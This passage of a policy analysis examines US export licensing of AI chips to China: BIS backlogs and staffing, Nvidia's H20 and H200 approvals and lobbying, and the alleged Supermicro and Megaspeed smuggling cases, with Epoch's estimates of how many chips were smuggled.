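These samples are small, and both surveys drew on companies with a stake in faster licensing. CSIS distributed its survey through three trade associations and warned that firms with bad experiences were more likely to respond. About two-thirds of its respondents were in the semiconductor industry. The official average includes many routine cases. In fiscal 2023, about a third of all applications were for military items, largely aircraft parts, that had moved to BIS from the State Department's control list, and BIS approved 92% of those applications. A survey also gives a company with five stalled chip applications the same weight as one with hundreds of quick approvals. The official average could therefore be 62 days even if many chip companies waited half a year or more.

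### Staff losses and control from the top

BIS's headcount has fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to personnel data cited by Transport Topics. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees have left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with BIS's operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

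The smaller headcount alone explains little of the backlog, though. If applications fell by 15% while staff fell by about a fifth, each remaining employee had only about 6% more applications. The loss of experience probably mattered more, since a new engineer can't quickly replace someone who has reviewed chipmaking tools for a decade. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained about a lack of semiconductor expertise.

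Kessler's reported insistence on being able to veto nearly every license is another possible cause. BIS processed about 120 applications per working day in 2025. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take Kessler six hours a day. He has a computer system that speeds up the checks and lets him block any license, so he presumably looks closely at only some. Sources also told Transport Topics that Lutnick often demanded the final word. The person familiar with the bureau denied this and said tighter control had not caused a backlog.

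Exporters also had a harder time reaching the bureau. "I'm not trying to grow communication externally with exporters," Kessler said in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He let staff discuss the details of pending applications but wanted to minimize other contact. Some distance is reasonable, because reviewers who talk to companies all day may come to see things their way. But several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn an application's status. Transport Topics also reported that when companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him to get a license approved. Both practices favor companies with money and connections, so limiting routine contact may have increased the risk of capture.

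BIS disputes that it is unresponsive. Its exporter services office answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. Some of the increase may have come from companies asking about pending licenses.

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, mainly to pay for hundreds of enforcement jobs. For 2027 the bureau wants to add 370 more enforcement staff (Torres 2026, *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era*). It has also asked for 38 specialized engineers, but according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they would serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases as well as making license determinations. BIS uses "licensing determination" to mean a finding on whether a transaction needed a license at all, often for an investigation. It's therefore unclear how much time these engineers would spend on the backlog.

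### More careful or only slower?

The administration mainly answers its critics by saying that it ended a habit of approving nearly every license application. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that officials had previously "rubber-stamped" licenses even for sensitive technologies. BIS's strongest evidence is the number of licenses for Entity List companies. It counts more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, or about 44 a month, and only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

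That is a real tightening, but about a third of applications involving listed Chinese parties had already failed between 2018 and 2023, so "rubber-stamping" describes the earlier period poorly. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee took up 614 disputed cases, less than 2% of all applications, and 45 of them went on to the next level. The low share of disputes might mean that most cases were easy or that the departments didn't look at them hard enough.

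The 16 approvals don't prove that BIS became more careful, either. An agency that studied every application and found almost all of them dangerous would approve very few, but so would one that left most of them unreviewed. BIS's report doesn't include the number of applications involving listed companies or the number it denied.

The bureau does not seem to have used much of the extra time to investigate buyers. In fiscal 2025 it carried out 54 checks on foreign parties before shipment, about one for every 560 applications. It also did 1,786 checks after shipment. Those can catch diversion and help with a buyer's next application, but they come too late for the license under which the goods were sent. Reviewers can also use intelligence and company records, so the number of checks is only a partial measure of how carefully they review applications.

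Several firms told CSIS that applications for China were stuck at final approval while BIS's leaders decided on policy. The technical review should be over by that stage, so further waiting adds little to it. The delay in licensing Nvidia's H20 chip is also hard to attribute to careful review, because officials had already confirmed publicly, in the summer of 2025, that Nvidia could sell the chip to China. *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (Maritime Professional, 2025) reports that BIS had still issued no licenses about two weeks after Nvidia announced the government's assurance.

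A hold can still be useful when officials are unsure about a technology, because they can approve an export later but can't easily recover a machine that has shipped. But a hold that lasts a year is in practice a denial, and it may protect less than it seems to. In Zheng's survey, 82% of companies said that foreign suppliers offered comparable alternatives to the goods in their pending applications. Companies have a strong incentive to say this, but where it's true, the American firm loses the sale and the buyer gets the capability anyway.

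BIS became stricter with blacklisted companies. For the rest of its caseload, the evidence points more to slower decisions than to better ones, although the unexplained rise to 60 days in 2024 could partly reflect closer scrutiny of more complicated cases. Better data would help settle the question, and a House bill, H.R. 8289, would require BIS to send Congress quarterly reports with median and average processing times by country and type of item, according to Congress Docket. The reports would also show how many applications were on hold and how many a licensing officer had already signed off.

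## Nvidia's China chips: rule changes, lobbying and approvals

Between October 2022 and January 2026, the US government made five changes to the terms on which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell to China. Nvidia responded to the first two by designing new chips to fit the rules. During the later ones, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised the matter with the President.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

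The October 2022 rule required a license only for chips that had both processing power equivalent to at least 4,800 on the later TPP scale and a data transfer speed between chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. For China, Nvidia cut the transfer speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. It then modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

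Link speed matters because a company training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. But engineers can partly make up for a slow link by arranging the work so that less data has to move. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses too. It also limited processing power per square millimeter of chip, to stop companies from selling many small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then built the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a new limit of 2,400.

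| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | License needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 | Since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 | Since October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 | Since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | Since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | Since launch |

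The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but faster memory, and the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read roughly the whole model from memory for each word it produces. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can produce at most about 57 words a second for a single user. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 words. The H100 is still far better for training and for serving many users at once.

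None of this was illegal. The rules set numerical limits, and Nvidia designed chips that stayed within them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around a cutoff the very next day, but the H20 needed no license until April 2025. The H20 case counts against BIS's 2024 claim that limits based on technical capability are more durable than case-by-case review, because it shows that companies can design around a published limit. They can't do that with an official's discretion, but they can lobby the official, and from 2025 lobbying was the more important route.

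### The H20 and the 15% that nobody paid

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now required a license for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell there. In July the government reversed itself, days after Huang met President Trump. Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the reversal as part of a bargain with China over rare-earth magnets. In August, shortly after Huang met Trump again, BIS began issuing licenses. Trump then announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

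The government had no obvious way to collect the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees for license applications. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees under oath in December 2026 that the administration had expected the 15%. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Nvidia declined to pay unless the law required it, and paid nothing on the small number of H20s it shipped. Chinese officials had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chip.

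The episode is hard to explain on security grounds, because a payment to the Treasury did not make the H20 safer to sell in August than it had been in April. Officials may have decided that April's license requirement was a mistake, or they may never have thought the H20 very dangerous and restricted it to have something to trade for magnets. That can be a sensible way to bargain, but it gives the license requirement a purpose that a reviewer cannot assess from an application.

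### The January 2026 rule

Huang and Teter met Trump at the White House on December 3, 2025. By Teter's account, the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the chip the government had blocked in April. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States.

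BIS carried out the decision with the January rule, which opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had earlier designed chips to stay within the limits, but this time BIS appears to have based the limits on existing products. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

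To qualify for case-by-case review, an applicant has to meet conditions that the law firm Covington (2026) sets out one by one:

| Subject | What the applicant must certify or show |
|---|---|
| US availability | The chip is on sale in the United States, with its specifications and the number shipped to US customers |
| US supply | Exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for US users |
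| Volume | Exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the TPP of identical chips shipped for use in the United States since launch |
| Forbidden users | No military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no Entity List or certain sanctioned parties, including by remote access |
| Customer screening | The recipient checks its own customers well enough to keep out forbidden remote users |
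| Cloud customers | The intended cloud customers located in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Models | A recipient selling cloud services will not transfer model weights to unauthorized users, or give forbidden users access to algorithms trained on the chips |
| Site security | A description of the recipient's physical security |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips, or a representative sample, before export |

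The volume limit lets a company export to China up to half as many units of a chip as it has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for US use, it could export 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have an allowance of zero, so the rule also stops companies from using this route for chips designed to stay just under export-control thresholds. Older chips get the largest allowances because every US sale since launch counts.

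Most of the other conditions depend on what the seller and buyer say about the buyer. The only outside check is the laboratory test, which can show what a chip does but not who will use it.

The testing also lets the government collect its 25%. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and the day before the rule took effect Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting those that help build up the American technology supply chain. An H200 bound for China has to enter the United States for testing, so it would presumably incur the tariff, as Covington notes. If its customs value were $30,000, the Treasury would receive $7,500. A seller can't avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports from abroad.

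This solved the government's problem with the 15%, since a tariff on imports is not formally a tax on exports. There is also a security argument for American testing, because BIS can supervise a laboratory in Texas more easily than one in Taiwan. But the arrangement gives the government a financial interest in approving licenses. The money goes to the Treasury, not to BIS, so it probably matters little to licensing officers but more to the people who instruct them.

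### 879,868 chips approved, few delivered

Normally the public would have learned almost nothing about how BIS applied the rule. But on November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the licensing records, calling it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export-control law (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). In a summary dated May 11, BIS listed approvals for 879,868 chips on 21 applications, against 3,444,160 chips requested, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the quantities for nine recipients, which together account for 572,000 chips:

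| Chinese group | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The figure of 75,000 chips appears seven times. Officials judging each case on its merits would be unlikely to give exactly the same number to DiDi, a ride-hailing company, and Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud services. The figure looks like a standard quota, which would fit Teter's testimony that Under Secretary Kessler wanted a single set of license terms. A quota is easier to administer and harder for one buyer to lobby over. But ByteDance and Tencent each got the quota twice, once from Nvidia and once, through a subsidiary, from AMD.

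Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, rejected the idea that BIS had approved everything, telling CNBC, "It sounds like they approved about one out of every four." Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, that BIS seemed to apply "little scrutiny". The ratio doesn't show how strict BIS was, because an exporter can ask for far more than it expects to get. Nvidia applied on December 19, nearly four weeks before the new rule took effect, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. The approved quantities are also large. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so each 75,000-chip approval would support a computing cluster three-quarters the size of the 100,000-H100 cluster that Elon Musk's xAI opened in 2024, which was then among the largest in the world.

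Critics focused on the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar an export. The January rule excludes military end users and companies on the Entity List, which is separate. The Pentagon also added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. More troubling, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low", according to the committee, so reviewers can't use the rating to tell one application from another.

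For months, hardly any of these chips arrived. BIS's May records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

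The Chinese government did most of the restricting, so the low deliveries are weak evidence of how careful BIS was. In January it reportedly told companies that it would block H200 imports except in special cases, such as academic research. By August it was letting in limited numbers under its own case-by-case licenses. Most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November chips were piling up in Hong Kong.

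On November 17 Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, and the tariff on them could have brought in up to $600 million. On the same day Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped selling these licensed chips to China. Huang had resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 22 and announced it the next day (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap*, 2026). The directors said that input from the US government had left them confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026).

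### Who shaped the decisions

Nvidia lobbied hard, which is legal and proves little about capture. Teter helped direct a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). The campaign belonged to the Semiconductor Industry Association, where Teter was a board member, so Nvidia's share of the cost is unclear. Even the total is less than half a percent of one quarter's H200 revenue from China. Access to government officials was probably worth more than the spending. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

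The timing of the meetings is more suggestive. In July, August and December 2025, a favorable decision came within about a week of a meeting between Huang and Trump. But Trump may have held the meetings because decisions were already close, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that the meetings changed anything.

Teter's testimony about the license conditions is much stronger evidence. Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several US agencies at Kessler's request, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary, but Evans's reading of the full transcript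 supports its main points.

Kessler could reasonably have asked what Chinese cloud companies would accept, since regulators often ask companies whether a condition is workable, and a condition that every buyer rejects amounts to a ban. But the conditions were supposed to restrain these companies, and Nvidia, which would earn nothing unless they agreed, was speaking for them. According to Evans, Representative Ro Khanna raised reports that Nvidia had wanted to exempt purchases below $1 billion from some of the customer screening. Teter did not recall the final threshold, but said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to refuse the terms. If the $1 billion threshold applied to the cloud companies' own customers, almost none would have been large enough to face the extra screening.

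No one seems to have checked afterward where the chips went, either. Teter did not recall whether the licenses required follow-up inspections, and did not know of any by Nvidia inside China. Chinese buyers had also asked Nvidia to use two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called suspected "smuggling fronts". Both appear on Nvidia's applications, though Mast was not certain that BIS had approved sales to them. When asked about the allegation, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does matter under the January rule, because the forbidden users include the Chinese military.

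The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (November 2026) cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. For most companies, Kessler's bureau had become slower and his own veto more important. If he hurried one company's licenses while others waited, that is stronger evidence of favoritism than a generally permissive policy would be.

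This account warrants caution. All the sources are anonymous, and "recent months" may refer to applications decided after the 21 in the committee's records. BIS says its decisions involve consultation among several agencies. Nvidia's spokesperson said the process took "more than half a year", which is hard to reconcile with approvals dated within about five months of Trump's announcement, although the company may also be counting later negotiations over conditions. Five months is not especially fast either, given BIS's reported average of 62 days for all applications in 2025. Kessler may have been speeding up cases that had already waited a long time.

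Citing six high-level sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump approved restrictions on suspected diverters of Nvidia chips in May, August and November 2026, but that Lutnick and Kessler held them up and Commerce did not impose them. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under federal investigation. Lutnick argued that acting "will start a trade war with China", while the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury wanted to go ahead. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest.

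### The dispute over G42

The allegations about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, involve a possible benefit to the President's family. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, chairs the company. US officials had worried for years about its links to Chinese technology firms, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment as it developed closer ties with Microsoft. In November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

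Two months earlier, the New York Times had reported that, while the Emirates were negotiating for chips, an investment firm also led by Tahnoon was putting $2 billion into a deal using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House has denied any connection between the crypto and chip deals, and the Times found no direct evidence that one was offered in return for the other.

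A reasonable policy argument for the sales is that the Emirates would otherwise build their data centers with Chinese equipment, but nobody outside the government can tell whether that argument decided the case. When the president's family has a financial tie to the buyer's chairman, a licensing officer is under pressure to approve the sale even if nobody mentions the tie, and the export-control process has no rule for handling such a conflict.

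### The case for selling

Huang argues that restrictions would give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, a protected home market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia's chips would keep writing software for them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers to learn from and less money for research. China would then stay dependent on a supply that Washington could later cut off. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick of this.

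Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should not sell powerful chips to China at all. He and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, both have a commercial interest in whether these sales are allowed, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

The case for selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. If Huawei can't find buyers for everything it makes, each H200 takes a sale from it and Huang's argument has force. If Huawei already sells its entire output and can't make more, the H200s add to China's computing power. US limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep Huawei's output below demand, so the case for selling chips weakens as those limits become more effective.

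Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, so it evidently shared Huang's view that American chips would hold them back. But a government that sees dependence on American chips as a threat can ration them, using them to fill gaps while its own industry grows. China appears to have done roughly that since August.

The bargaining argument doesn't depend on any of this. If China eased its restrictions on rare-earth magnets because the United States allowed chip sales, the trade might have been worth some risk from the sales. Cabinet members and the President are the right people to make such a trade. The trade becomes a problem for licensing when BIS presents the result as a judgment that the chips are safe to sell.

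### What would tell policy from capture

There was a plausible policy case for allowing H200 sales, and a president can choose to accept it. AMD also benefited, with at least 300,000 approved chips, which counts against the idea that officials were doing only Nvidia a favor, though it would fit a policy written to benefit the chip industry as a whole. The way officials set the terms looks much worse, because the restricted companies edited the restrictions and nobody appears to have checked compliance.

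The drafts of the license conditions would be the most useful evidence. Investigators could compare the text Kessler sent to Teter with the Chinese companies' edits and the final licenses. If BIS accepted only changes that clarified the wording or removed unworkable demands, asking the buyers was defensible. If it weakened customer screening because Alibaba wanted it to, that would be capture by almost any definition.

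An internal analysis showing how H200 sales would affect Huawei would support the dependence argument if it was written before December 3, 2025. One written later would be less convincing, because officials may have been looking for reasons to support a decision Trump had already made. To support the bargaining argument, the government should be able to name what China gave in return and show that it was ready to withdraw the licenses if China broke the deal.

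The files on the 21 applications should also show which departments objected and what reasons BIS gave for going ahead. Defense, Energy and State can appeal a decision they dislike, and it would help to know whether any did. If none did, their objections may have been mild, or they may have thought an appeal was pointless once the President had announced the policy. Lutnick is due to testify under oath on December 17, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026), and senators could ask him for the files.

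## Smuggled AI chips

The House committee's licensing records cover only chips that someone asked permission to sell to China. Smugglers sent others there without permission, and by one estimate those chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In the largest cases, prosecutors allege that a buyer in a permitted country ordered the chips, lied about who would use them, and sent them on to China.

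### Dummy servers

The biggest case involves Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they worked through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, which ordered servers from Supermicro and, with the defendants' help, produced false documents presenting itself as the end user. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

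The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on these servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a figure only on shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, quotes prosecutors alleging that most of the servers ended up in China and that the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many. Epoch estimates that the purchases included about 80,000 chips. If each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, running them all would take 120 megawatts, so anyone who had asked to see the buyer's electricity contract could have spotted that it lacked the power to use them.

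Supermicro did audit the buyer. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that, according to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor for the first audit, in late 2024. The indictment also alleges that before the second, in August 2025, Sun and Chang stocked the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes, which Sun expected to take about 100 people. Sun reported afterward that the audit had covered 2,107 units. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance employee was allegedly off site at entertainment paid for by the buyer.

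In December 2025 a BIS officer came to inspect the servers. Sun allegedly prepared the replicas again, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and answered the officer's questions as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm. Replicas can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers, but not one who opens some boxes at random and switches the machines on. Even if only one server in ten were fake, testing 20 at random would find at least one fake about 88% of the time.

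Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors haven't accused Supermicro itself, which said the defendants broke its policies. But in 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements, and according to the sentencing memo, the fines were sufficient to deter other companies.

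### Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, appears to be separate from the buyer in the March indictment. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch quotes. When Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 doesn't prove that any chips went to China, because some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center, so Epoch's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

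On December 8, 2026, prosecutors accused Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies as a front. One of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

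Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told Sun that Megaspeed was the real buyer, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). A hold on one named customer offers little protection if a co-founder is willing to arrange the order under another company's name.

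Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, so both suppliers had cut the company off, at least officially, almost a year before Trump reportedly first approved restrictions on suspected diverters. Unlike a supplier refusing a customer, the government needs more than suspicion to blacklist a company. But by late 2026 Commerce had delayed imposing the restrictions for so long that a lack of evidence is a poor explanation.

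Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Prosecutors have charged nobody at Megaspeed or Nvidia (Shalev, 2026, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*). Shao and Chang are at large, so Liaw's trial may be the only one to test the allegations.

### What Nvidia said

In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and on another occasion dismissed the reports as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. Prosecutors now say that at least $510 million of servers were diverted in the spring of that year. Nvidia knew that people were trying to divert its chips, but it may not have known about these diversions, since server makers buy the chips and deal with many of the final customers themselves.

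In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand. He certified that the servers weren't going to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes how the deal failed. English had paid more than $20 million when he asked the seller to copy two partners into an email about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them ran a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chipmaker then couldn't verify the Thai buyer, and the sale never went through. A second order, for 500 servers on behalf of another Thai company, also failed. Prosecutors charged English and both partners in March 2026.

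Nvidia said the case showed that its due diligence "works well", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The Daily Signal reported that Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off law enforcement themselves, and they deserve credit for that. But English made the evidence very easy for the seller to find. The case shows that company checks can stop careless outsiders, but Liaw, if the allegations are true, was an insider who knew what the auditors would look for. Insiders may also have helped in Taiwan, which in August 2026 indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, over forged documents that covered up server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

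In early December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. His assurances about this customer carry less weight than usual because he has acknowledged an affair with a former head of Megaspeed. Inquisitr, citing the Associated Press, reported that the revelations led him to resign briefly in November. The indictment doesn't accuse the former Megaspeed head of wrongdoing, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. While Huang was out, Nvidia's board set up a three-member committee on export controls and had the company's trade compliance staff report directly to it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). The reform is sensible because it puts some distance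 between the staff who check customers and those who sell to them.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators found. Epoch estimated the total through the end of 2025 in two ways, one starting where chips leave the legal supply chain and the other where dealers resell them in China. It expressed both estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

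For the diversion route, Epoch listed public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale method estimates smuggling from the number of dealers and how much each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. If 75 dealers each sell 1,600 chips a year, they sell 120,000 in total. If dealers handle 82% of all smuggled chips, and users import the rest for themselves, the total is about 146,000 chips a year. Sales per dealer is the weakest input, and Epoch generally used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for it.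 This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch's combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million more from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips would be about 35% of its total at the median, 19% at the low end and 57% at the high end.

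The two estimates agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that disagreement would have been surprising. Both also draw on the same newspaper investigations, and a few cases appear in both. Epoch combined them by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either estimate alone. The narrower range would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but a reporter who exaggerated the trade could push both up. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range.

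### The detection rate

The diversion estimate depends most on how much smuggling investigators and journalists have detected. The total is the detected amount divided by the share detected. If they have found 100,000 chips, the total varies like this:

| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 |
| 60% | about 167,000 |
| 80% | 125,000 |

The same 100,000 chips are therefore consistent with either a huge smuggling industry or one that the authorities have already mostly found. Epoch used a median detection rate of about 25%. It gives the range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note, but the discrepancy matters little because the low detection rates produce the enormous totals. Working backward from the 25% also suggests that Epoch treated only about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents as having reached China.

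Epoch based its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also argued that investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually trace earlier shipments. This approach is reasonable, but tax agencies routinely audit returns, and nobody audits the world's data centers in the same way.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. The true detection rate therefore depends mostly on whether investigators have missed another case of that size. If they have missed one as big as Supermicro's, the real total could be up to 141,000 H100-equivalents higher than the known total. The December indictment strengthens the Megaspeed allegations, which in April were based only on journalism, but it doesn't establish how many of the 50,000 chips reached China.

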